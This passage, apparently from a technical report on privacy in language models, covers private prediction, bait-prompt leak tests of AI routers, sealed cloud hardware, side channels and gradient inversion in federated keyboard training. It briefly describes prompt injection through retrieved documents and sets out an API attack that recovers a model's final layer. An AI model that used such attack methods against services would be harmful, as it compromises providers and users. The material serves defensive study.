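*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the variety by giving every teacher the same random numbers. The service draws one number for each token in the vocabulary, and each teacher combines these numbers with its own probabilities to choose a token. Teachers with identical probabilities always choose the same word, so all 100 votes go to one of the ten words, and with new random numbers they may all go to another. Each teacher still chooses each word with the probability it assigned to that word. Two teachers whose probabilities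 overlap by 90% agree 82% of the time. The teachers don't see each other's probabilities, so one record can still change at most one vote, and the privacy accounting stays the same.

Shared random numbers also help separate common knowledge from secrets. A word can have an average probability of 10% because all 100 teachers give it 10%, or because ten teachers give it 100% and the other 90 give it 0%. With independent draws, it gets about ten votes in both cases. With shared numbers, the widely supported word gets all 100 votes one time in ten, while the word supported by only ten teachers always gets ten. A service that releases only words with at least 20 votes would sometimes release the common word but never the possible secret. If a user asked for a patient's ID number, every teacher would give a different one, so the service would return nothing.

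### Noise only where the models disagree

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, the amount of noise depends on how much the outputs vary with the data, not on the worst case. To measure that variation, the developer lists the datasets that might be the real one and runs the program on them. *PAC Privacy* (2022) notes that the method works only if the developer can simulate the process that generated the data.

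In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied this to text in September 2026. They made 128 overlapping subsets of a private collection of 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted secrets, with each record in exactly 64 subsets. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2-small on each subset and picked one subset at random to be the real one. Only that choice is secret, and the proof assumes that the attacker knows all the records and all 128 models.

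For each token, the public model lists its 200 most likely candidates, and every private model votes for one of them. If all 128 private models agree, the service releases that token without noise, since the answer would be the same whichever model was the real one. Otherwise, the service adds noise to the real model's vote, scaled to the disagreement, and releases the highest-scoring token among those that received votes. When the models sample their tokens, they share random numbers, much as in Hot PATE, so that they don't disagree by chance.

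The guarantee limits mutual information, which is the average amount an attacker learns from the output about which version is real. It is measured in nats, and identifying one of 128 equally likely versions takes ln 128, or about 4.85 nats. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas proved in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that the information from successive answers adds up, even when an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. This holds only if the service tracks what an ideal attacker would have concluded so far and sets the noise accordingly. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the proof to text, where the service's own output becomes part of the next question.

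With a limit of 2⁻³² nats per token, a million tokens reveal at most

2⁻³² × 1,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

Each record is in half of the versions, so an attacker who guesses blindly about membership is right 50% of the time. Pinsker's inequality converts the information into a limit on the attacker's success:

success ≤ 0.5 + √(information / 2) = 0.5 + √(0.000116) ≈ 51.08%.

Because of the square root, 100 times as many tokens would allow ten times the gain, for a limit of about 61%.

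Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimated that sessions of up to 4,096 tokens actually leaked about 17% of the amount they counted against the privacy budget. This is probably because the accounting counts every token, while the models disagreed on only about one in six.

### How much of the private learning survives

The researchers compared their method with their own version of PMixED on the same articles. They set both to the same limit on membership inference, 73.1%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1 and is much looser than the 51.08% above. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and the public model scored 24.4%. The "gain kept" is the share of each method's non-private improvement over the public model that remained after adding privacy. PMixED's figures use the more generous of two interpretations of its privacy budget.

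| Tokens covered | PAC accuracy | PAC gain kept | PMixED accuracy | PMixED gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 98% | 26.4% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 98% | 25.1% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.9% | 98% | 24.5% | 3% |

The 98% figure doesn't include the performance lost by training each model on only half of the articles. Even at 2⁻³² nats per token, the PAC method kept 84% of the gain of an ordinary model trained on all the articles when it sampled its words, and 74% when it always chose the top word.

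Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tightened the privacy budget, because nearly all the benefit came from tokens where the 128 models agreed. At the strictest setting, the noise was about 20,000 times the size of a vote, so where the models disagreed, the service was in effect picking at random among the words that had any votes. On 70% of those tokens, no model had voted for the right word anyway.

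The comparison is probably unfair to PMixED because the researchers had so few articles that they divided them into at most 32 parts, while PMixED's own tests used 80. PMixED also offers differential privacy, a stronger guarantee. The test used one small model and one dataset, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a larger model. Running 128 models at once made generation five times slower than running one.

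### What the PAC guarantee leaves out

Mutual information is an average, and *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) points out that mechanisms limiting it lack the worst-case protection of differential privacy unless the developer adds further constraints. For example, a total limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats would allow a service to reveal exactly which version was real in about one in 20,000 interactions and nothing in the rest. The noise in this method wouldn't produce that pattern, but the limit alone doesn't rule it out.

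The guarantee also covers only which version is real. Suppose one patient wrote ten of the records. Each version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten, so every version probably contains at least one. If all 128 models learned the patient's name from those records, they could all predict it, and the service would output it without noise. Assigning each patient's records to versions as a group would prevent this.

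GPT-2-small didn't memorise the planted secrets well enough to print them, even when a stronger training run repeated them 4,096 times, so the researchers made the 64 models whose versions contained a secret vote for it. Without noise, an attacker could tell almost perfectly from one released token whether the secret was in the real version. With a limit of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the attacker's advantage was indistinguishable from zero. A more basic problem was that the service still released the secret token about half the time, whether or not the real version contained it.

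That happens because half of the models vote for the secret and heavy noise makes either outcome equally likely. Seeing the secret then proves nothing about the real version, but the person's secret is still exposed. A secret of ten such tokens would be output in full about once in 1,000 attempts, so preventing extraction requires a separate protection here, as it did with the books.

### Private documents in the prompt

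All these methods protect a model's training text. Many services also put private documents, such as a patient's notes, into the prompt, and the model can repeat them regardless of how it was trained. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) explains that existing differential privacy defences fit this case poorly because they choose documents at random to strengthen the guarantee, whereas a useful service has to choose relevant ones.

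*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects chosen words within a document. Someone first marks the sensitive words, such as names and dates. To paraphrase the document, the model predicts each token from a copy with those words blanked out and from copies that each restore one category of them. The service mixes these predictions as PMixED does, using the prediction from the blanked copy in place of the public model's.

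The DP-Fusion paper tested its method on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The attacker saw the paraphrase and the rest of the document and picked the missing words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time against an ordinary paraphrase, 28% against a paraphrase of the blanked copy, and 26% to 29% against DP-Fusion. DP-Fusion's text was only slightly closer to the original than with simple blanking, though the difference was larger on medical documents with more sensitive words.

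The formal guarantee is weak, because its ε of between 16 and 66 would by itself let an attacker be almost certain about the private text. The attack results are therefore better evidence of protection. The guarantee also covers only the marked words, and a standard tool for finding them missed 3.9%. DP-Fusion may be more useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the service retrieves. When Thareja and colleagues limited the influence of each retrieved passage, the attack's success rate fell from at least 90% to zero at several settings.

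### Recovering parameters through the interface

PMixED's guarantee, like PATE's, fails if someone copies the models trained on the private text. The PAC proof would technically still hold, since it assumes the attacker already knows all 128 models, but a thief could search them for memorised text. DP-Fusion doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee assumes an attacker who may know the model's parameters but not the document.

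*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that ordinary customers could recover some of a commercial model's parameters by querying it. The attack targets the final layer, which is the model's last table of parameters. The model reduces each prompt to a list of h numbers and multiplies it by this table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but because the scores are computed from only h numbers, they can vary in only h independent directions. If h were 2, the scores for almost any third prompt would be a combination of the scores for the first two. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h prompts can count the directions to find h. A standard matrix calculation then gives the table, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

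OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already first, and use the returned probabilities to calculate the differences between the scores. Doing this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries per prompt.

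"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the final layers of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. It found that the hidden dimension h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both values. For one version of GPT-3.5, finding h cost about $200, and recovering the full layer would cost an estimated $2,000.

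OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major models no longer accept the queries that the attack used. As a further defence, the paper proposes adding noise to the scores that depends on a secret key and on the model's internal state for the prompt. Repeating a prompt returns the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away. If the noise were fresh on every query, about 40 repetitions would be enough to do so.

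The final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines how to recover deeper parts, but only in a simplified setting. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey published in November, still uses the 2024 attack to illustrate exact recovery of parameters. The greater danger to a private prediction service is probably someone copying the model files from its servers, which a limit on queries can't prevent.

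## Keeping users' queries private: two million planted secrets and sealed hardware

Private training and private prediction protect the people whose records were used to train a model, but not the prompts users send to it. Most services promise not to keep or read those prompts, and in 2026 a security firm tested such promises on a large scale.

### Two million prompts with bait

HD Moore, chief research officer at the US cybersecurity firm Dragos, led a team that sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, and nobody could plausibly guess it, so if someone opened the address or tried the key, the team knew that the prompt had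 leaked and by which route.

The route matters because many developers don't deal directly with a model's maker. They use a router such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one account and forwards each request to a hosting company, which may forward it again. The team mapped about 2,000 routes and found hundreds that included a system it could not identify.

Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes the company's account, which describes compromises at three or more hosting providers. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They searched the accounts' storage, tried to switch on AI models and tried to add their own users so they could return. The hosts had been handling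 real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Moore therefore concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

Other secrets leaked without a break-in. The team sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using the secrets. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

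Privacy settings didn't reliably keep queries private either. From July to October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later identified the lab to Reuters as MiniMax. The visits typically came two or three days after the request, from a connection in Singapore. They occurred only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models on their servers. One address also turned up weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging platform, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

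MiniMax replied that its security system had collected web links from messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said that it had stopped this and deleted the stored addresses, and that it had not kept full conversations. The automatic link opening could explain the visits from Singapore, but MiniMax's statement did not address the Feishu chat or the attempts to download private code mentioned in MiniMax requests.

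OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported that OpenRouter had not named the three, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which cites OpenRouter's statement, lists Together AI, Phala and Novita. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala reported an intruder on a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model. Novita said a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax's official service from 28 May to 11 November. The removed companies are therefore probably not exactly the three compromised hosts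 that Dragos counted.

### What planted secrets can prove

If someone uses a planted secret, that is strong evidence that the prompt containing it leaked. But an unused secret is only weak evidence that the prompt stayed private, because someone may have copied the prompt and ignored the secret.

If Dragos had spread its prompts evenly, each of the 2,000 routes would have received about 1,000. A host that copied 1% of those prompts and acted on every secret it found would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping notice. If it acted on only one copied secret in a thousand, the test would have about a 1% chance of catching it. A company that quietly saved prompts to train its next model might never use the planted secrets, and the test would then miss it.

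The results are therefore a minimum for the routes that Dragos tested, not an industry-wide rate. Techno-Science likewise notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Researchers also cannot always identify the culprit from the bait. They saw unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone in Russia had opened them.

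The test does show that a zero-retention setting can fail without the customer noticing. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* lists places where a request may persist, including temporary logs, caches and records for monitoring abuse. OpenAI says that it keeps no prompts or answers from eligible business customers who choose zero retention. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days for certain models to monitor safety. The next company in the chain may have different terms, and according to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first company to receive a request.

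### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. The model has to work on readable text, so the server must decrypt the request, and ordinary end-to-end encryption can't hide it from the server. Apple's design tries to prevent the server from keeping or revealing the text, and lets the user's device check this before it sends anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process, which has four main stages.

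1. The phone checks the server. As the server starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of all the software it loads, a short value that changes if the software changes at all. A security chip signs a statement with this fingerprint and the server's public key, which is the attestation. The phone accepts the server only if the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches a release in a public log.
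2. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers that passed this check can open it. The equipment that passes the request along has no key.
3. The server answers and deletes the data. It has no remote login for staff and no general logging system, and only a fixed set of approved measurements can leave it. It also encrypts its disk with a random key that changes at every restart, so nobody can read leftover data afterwards.
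4. Outsiders inspect the software. Apple publishes the finished program files of every release, and nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection.

Apple also tries to prevent an attacker from singling out one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the request carries a single-use token that proves it is legitimate without identifying the user. If there were 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 50 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could open at most about 0.5% of requests. The attacker also couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to that server without compromising other parts of the system.

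The public log deters Apple from cheating but doesn't make cheating impossible. Apple writes both the server software and the phone software that checks it, so it could release a server version that copies prompts, and phones would accept it. The evidence would stay in the log, but researchers might not find it at once, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it.

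Researchers can run the server software in a simulated environment on a Mac and earn rewards for reporting flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the parts whose source code is public, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter on outgoing logs. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled program files, which are much harder to read.

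The security company Trail of Bits considered the design far better than many existing ones. Its *PCC* (2024) also points out that Apple can keep its promise to store nothing only if the servers just answer requests. If Apple used the requests for training, some of the data would remain in the model. Apple's description mentions only answering requests.

### Sealed servers at other companies

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. The company that owns the building is therefore no longer the one that wrote the software, and the servers use chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra precautions. Apple keeps a tamper-evident register of every Google machine in the system, and for the most sensitive components it requires signed evidence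 that traces back to at least two independent manufacturers. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips in sealed servers, which the user's device checks before it sends data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found a timing weakness that could help link requests to users under some conditions, though Google considered it low risk. The reviewers concluded that the design limited the risk from outsiders and from unexpected processing, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. Apple's public log addresses that risk more directly, since a company-wide decision to expose data would still leave a trace in the log.

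OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test of Private Inference with a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. Private Inference also uses isolated hardware. OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch. Phones can run the same kind of check on servers that help train a model, as the next section describes.

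Sealed chips run models only slightly slower than normal, according to their makers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports speeds of up to 98% of normal. Small tasks slow down more because encryption adds a delay each time the processor sends work to the graphics chip.

The operator of a sealed server can no longer read prompts to spot misuse. OpenAI began deploying one response, Private Safety Processing, in September 2026. Its automated checks look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of misuse. Similar checks might catch someone who is extracting books or copying a model's abilities. Sealing does not protect the people whose data trained the model, because a user who can get an ordinary chatbot to reproduce a letter from its training data can get a sealed one to do the same. The encryption,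 disguises and proofs described below do not protect them either.

### Attacks on sealed hardware

An attestation shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software is secure. NEAR AI, which sells sealed access to models, reported in November 2026 that an attacker had exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) says that the attacker could have watched requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attestation could have been accurate throughout, since the server was running the published software, which contained the flaw.

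NEAR AI said sealed hardware protects data from the operator but "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". It patched all its servers and said it would now examine that software as strictly as the hardware. Apple's design tries to limit the damage from such flaws by blocking new code while a server runs and separating the program that first handles a request from the rest.

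A more fundamental attack forges the attestation itself. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a probe costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. By watching these repetitions, the researchers recovered a secret signing key from an Intel processor. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass the user's check for sealed hardware.

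Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products resist attacks that require physical access. This is consistent with their documentation, but the exclusion makes the guarantee much less valuable to a customer who distrusts the data centre's owner, because the owner has physical access. An attacker would need physical access to only one vulnerable server to get a key, and could then use the key elsewhere until the manufacturer revoked it.

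Apple's precautions at Google's data centres address this threat. A forged Intel attestation wouldn't be enough where Apple also requires evidence from another manufacturer, and the machine would have to be in Apple's register. Forgery is still possible, but an attacker would have to defeat several companies' hardware at once.

Forging an attestation doesn't always require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A cloud company controls the firmware that starts its servers, and malicious firmware could skip the step that locks the memory settings. The company could then read and change protected memory and forge attestations. The attack worked every time. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates,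 which protect users only if their software rejects servers that haven't installed them.

In a diversion attack, the attestation is genuine but the user's data goes to a different machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied the way many services combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked an honest one. The research team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. An internet standards group is now using formal proofs to check new versions of the protocol.

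These attacks all show that sealed hardware's guarantee is conditional. It protects a prompt if no known attack works against the chip, the software inside has no exploitable flaw, the user's device rejects outdated versions, and the data reaches the machine that passed the check. Users are still much better protected than customers of the resellers in the Dragos test, because those resellers could read prompts without attacking anything.

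### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Even a perfectly secure server has to send its answer over a network. Chatbots usually send a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the text but not the size or timing of each packet, so a packet containing "hypertension" is still longer than one containing "no".

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested 28 language models, training classifiers to recognise from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. The watcher could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network, and needs no access to the chatbot company.

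Such a watcher would have difficulty because few conversations concern the topic. Suppose 100 conversations in a million do, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 99 relevant conversations and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, so less than 1% of accusations would be right. The researchers therefore simulated about this ratio of irrelevant to relevant conversations, and for many models the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the relevant ones with no false alarms. The test data came from a controlled experiment on one topic, so the error rate in real traffic would probably be higher. Even a short list with few errors would be useful to a government looking for dissidents.

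Several companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, responded by adding random text to each part of the stream, which obscures the packet sizes. Microsoft judged that this made the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. A service can also send tokens in larger batches, though the reply then appears less smoothly. Users can turn off streaming where the service allows it, but the total length of the answer remains visible.

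### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can protect queries without requiring users to trust the chip. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the prompt among several servers so that none of them can read it alone.

Suppose a user splits a secret number, 7, between two servers that will multiply it by 3, with all arithmetic wrapping round at 100. The user picks a random number, 62, and sends it to one server, and sends 45 to the other, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. Each server sees only a random-looking number. The servers multiply these by 3 and get 86 and 35, which the user adds to get 121, or 21 after wrapping. The protection fails if the servers share their numbers, so different organisations should run them.

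Adding and multiplying by known numbers are fast in this scheme, but a language model also has to compare numbers and compute curved functions, and the servers must exchange many messages to do so. A 2023 paper on a system called PUMA reports that three servers took about five minutes to produce one token from LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards. At that speed, the 670-token letter from the last section would take more than two days. By 2024, systems that use graphics chips had cut the time per token to under a minute, but a letter would still take hours. The method is much better suited to a classifier that gives one short answer than to a chatbot.

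### Disguising the prompt

A user can also change the prompt before sending it, most simply by replacing names and other identifiers with stand-ins and restoring the real ones in the answer. This takes almost no computation, and some services offer automatic filters for passwords and keys. These filters recognise known formats, so they miss sensitive text that doesn't look like a credential. The rest of the text can still identify the writer, as the experiments on inferring traits from ordinary writing showed.

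Random changes can provide a formal guarantee. The user's device replaces words at random before they leave, which is the coin-toss survey again with a vocabulary in place of "yes" and "no". With 50,000 possible words, the highest average chance of sending the true word at a given ε is

e^ε / (e^ε + 49,999).

| ε per word | Chance that the device sends the true word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
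| 8 | 5.6% |
| 11 | 54% |
| 13 | 90% |

Any ε large enough to keep the prompt readable gives even a single word little protection. For a prompt of 100 words at ε = 11 per word, simply adding the values gives 1,100. Practical methods therefore replace a word with others of similar meaning, and guarantee only that an observer can't easily tell close alternatives apart. "Diabetes" might become "hypertension", which hides the exact illness but not that the writer is ill, and may lead to a wrong answer.

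Another approach hides the real prompt among dummies. A user who sends nine believable fake prompts with each real one pays ten times as much, and an observer who can't tell them apart has a 10% chance of picking the right one. The protection weakens when the user returns to a subject. If the device draws nine new dummy topics each day from a list of 1,000, and the user asks about the same illness on two days, there is a 92% chance that the illness is the only topic that appears on both days. Keeping the same dummy topics for every follow-up would help, but the device would then have to invent nine convincing conversations.

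Running a model on one's own computers avoids all these compromises. Moore recommends it for the most sensitive data, and otherwise advises customers to deal directly with a major provider. It requires paying for hardware and staff, and it isn't possible with models whose parameters aren't available.

### Proving which model answered

Hiding a prompt doesn't stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model, as some of the resellers in the first section seem to have done. Sealed hardware can attest to the model's parameters as well as the software, so a user who trusts the chip can verify which model is running with little overhead.

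A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the parameters, and with each answer sends a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it from that prompt. Such proofs use the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that table A times table B equals C, you can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong C almost never passes. The customer can't run this check without the parameters, so the provider must run it and prove, without revealing them, that it did so correctly.

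Constructing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *zkLLM* (2024) reported constructing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in seconds. Construction at that speed is far too slow for a proof to accompany every reply in a chat.

Spot checks would reduce the computing needed. Suppose a reseller signs every answer and swaps in a cheaper model for 10% of them. A customer who later demands proofs for 50 answers chosen at random would have a 99.5% chance of catching the reseller, and the proofs would take about 12 hours of computing at that speed. If the service keeps no prompts, the customer would need to send those 50 again. The provider still sees every prompt, because it has to run the model on it, so a customer who wants both secrecy and proof would have to combine this method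 with one of the others.

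## Training on phones without collecting the data: Google's keyboard

Private training and private prediction both assume that a company has already collected the training records. Google tried to avoid collecting them for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which people have downloaded more than 5 billion times. Gboard suggests the next word as users type, and the most useful training text is what they write, including private messages. Google therefore left the text on the phones and trained the model there, a method called federated learning. The phones still have to send Google the results of this training, which can reveal the text before anyone queries the model.

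### How the phones train the model

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training process. Each round has three steps, and a model goes through hundreds or thousands of rounds.

1. Google's server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. Each phone trains its copy on text its owner has typed and sends back only the update, meaning the change in the parameters.
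3. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

The models are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters against VaultGemma's billion, and the finished model runs on the phone itself.

### Rebuilding the text from an update

An update is essentially a gradient that the phone computed from its owner's text. The simplest case is a single neuron in a linear layer, trained on one example. It multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds a bias b, so its output is y = w·x + b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then

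weight gradient = g × x

bias gradient = g

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x exactly. Suppose x is (3, 0, 5) and g is −0.2. The phone sends (−0.6, 0, −1.0) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias, and the division gives (3, 0, 5). If the phone multiplies both gradients by a learning rate, the rate cancels out. The division fails only when g is 0, in which case the example doesn't change the neuron's weights or bias. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same reasoning recovers the input to a whole network of such layers.

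When the phone averages over several examples, the division gives a mixture of their inputs. For example, if the phone also trains on (1, 4, 1) with g = −0.3, the result is (1.8, 2.4, 2.6). The mixture still leaks information about the inputs, and *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends the division to small batches of images.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can reconstruct training data from a gradient without a formula. The attacker starts with a random input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the real one. This method rebuilt small photographs almost perfectly and recovered sentences from a conference web page nearly word for word. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the models were untrained and the batches held at most eight examples.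 But Geiping and colleagues later rebuilt recognisable images from the gradients of trained networks, and recovered several images from a gradient averaged over 100 images.

Noise stopped the 2019 attack only when there was enough of it to cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 76.3% to 45.3%.

### Reading what someone typed on Gboard

Gboard's model is easier to attack than an image classifier because its output is a list of scores for the words in its dictionary, and training raises the scores of the words the user typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the model from the app and trained it on the sentence "learning online is not so private". The final layer has one bias for each of the 9,502 dictionary entries, and training moved the biases for the sentence's six words in the opposite direction from all the others.

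To find the word order, the attacker has the updated model extend sentences using only the recovered words, and keeps the sentences to which it gives a much higher probability than the original model did. This worked best when the phone had trained on its text many times, but it sometimes worked after a single pass. Training on up to 256 short messages at once barely protected the words. When the phones added noise, the attacker could often ignore the small changes the noise caused. Noise strong enough to ruin the reconstruction also ruined the model.

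Suliman and Leith simulated the phones with a public collection of text messages, so they did not read anyone's real typing. Names and slang outside the dictionary also appear as "unknown", which hides some of the most identifying words.

Larger models are vulnerable too. When a layer processes many tokens, its gradient combines all their inputs, so the true inputs lie in the space that the gradient spans. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches that space for the text. Against Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the attack scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap even after modest noise was added to the gradients. The same noise reduced an earlier attack's score to almost nothing.

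### Showing the server only the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server and reveals only the total. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the updates 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. A and B share the secret number 31, A and C share 55, and B and C share 18.

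- A sends 4 + 31 + 55 = 90.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 18 = −6, which wraps to 94.
- C sends 2 − 55 − 18 = −71, which wraps to 29.

The server adds these to get 213, which wraps to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2. It learns nothing else about the three numbers.

The method assumes that the other phones are real. Suliman and Leith point out that Google also runs the system that verifies phones, so it could put one real phone in a group of fakes and subtract the fakes' numbers, which it would know.

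A dishonest server can isolate one phone's update without using fake phones, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. It sends the ordinary model to its target and an altered one to every other phone, with parameters chosen so that the gradient is always zero. The sum of the updates then equals the target's update, however many phones take part and however good the cryptography is. A subtler version alters only the gradients of a few parameters, to test whether the target's data has some property. Phones could resist this by checking that they all received the same model, but the basic protocol doesn't require it. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes other ways to alter the model, such as inserting an extra layer from which the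 server can read single records.

### Protecting everything on one phone

Even a correctly computed sum can reveal information about one person, and so can the finished model. Anyone can extract the model from the app, so limiting queries wouldn't help, and Google has to make the training itself private. DP-SGD, the method used to train VaultGemma, gets much of its privacy from choosing batches at random, but Google can't choose phones at random because it depends on which phones are charging and connected.

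It uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) instead. Each phone clips its update to a maximum length, and the server adds noise to the running total of all updates instead of to each round separately. The server draws one piece of noise for each block of rounds. The total after round 7, for example, combines the blocks for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven.

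Each update now falls into several overlapping blocks, so each piece of noise has to be larger, but over many rounds the totals end up less noisy. Suppose a phone takes part once in 1,024 rounds. Every update belongs to 11 blocks, which makes each piece √11 times as large, and each total needs at most ten pieces. The noise in the total is then at most √(10 × 11) ≈ 10.5 units, compared with 32 units if every round had its own independent noise. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) describes BLT, a newer noise pattern that gives stronger guarantees than these blocks.

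Phones usually take part in training more than once, and each additional time adds to the privacy loss. A timer on the phone therefore prevents it from taking part again for a set period, often two to six days.

The privacy unit is the device, so the guarantee covers everything a phone contributed over the whole of training, far more than the 1,024 tokens covered by VaultGemma's guarantee. Someone who types on two phones gets less protection. The table lists some of the deployed guarantees, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. Its last column follows from the noise being normally distributed.

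| Next-word model | Year | ε | Highest share of correct guesses about whether a phone took part, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
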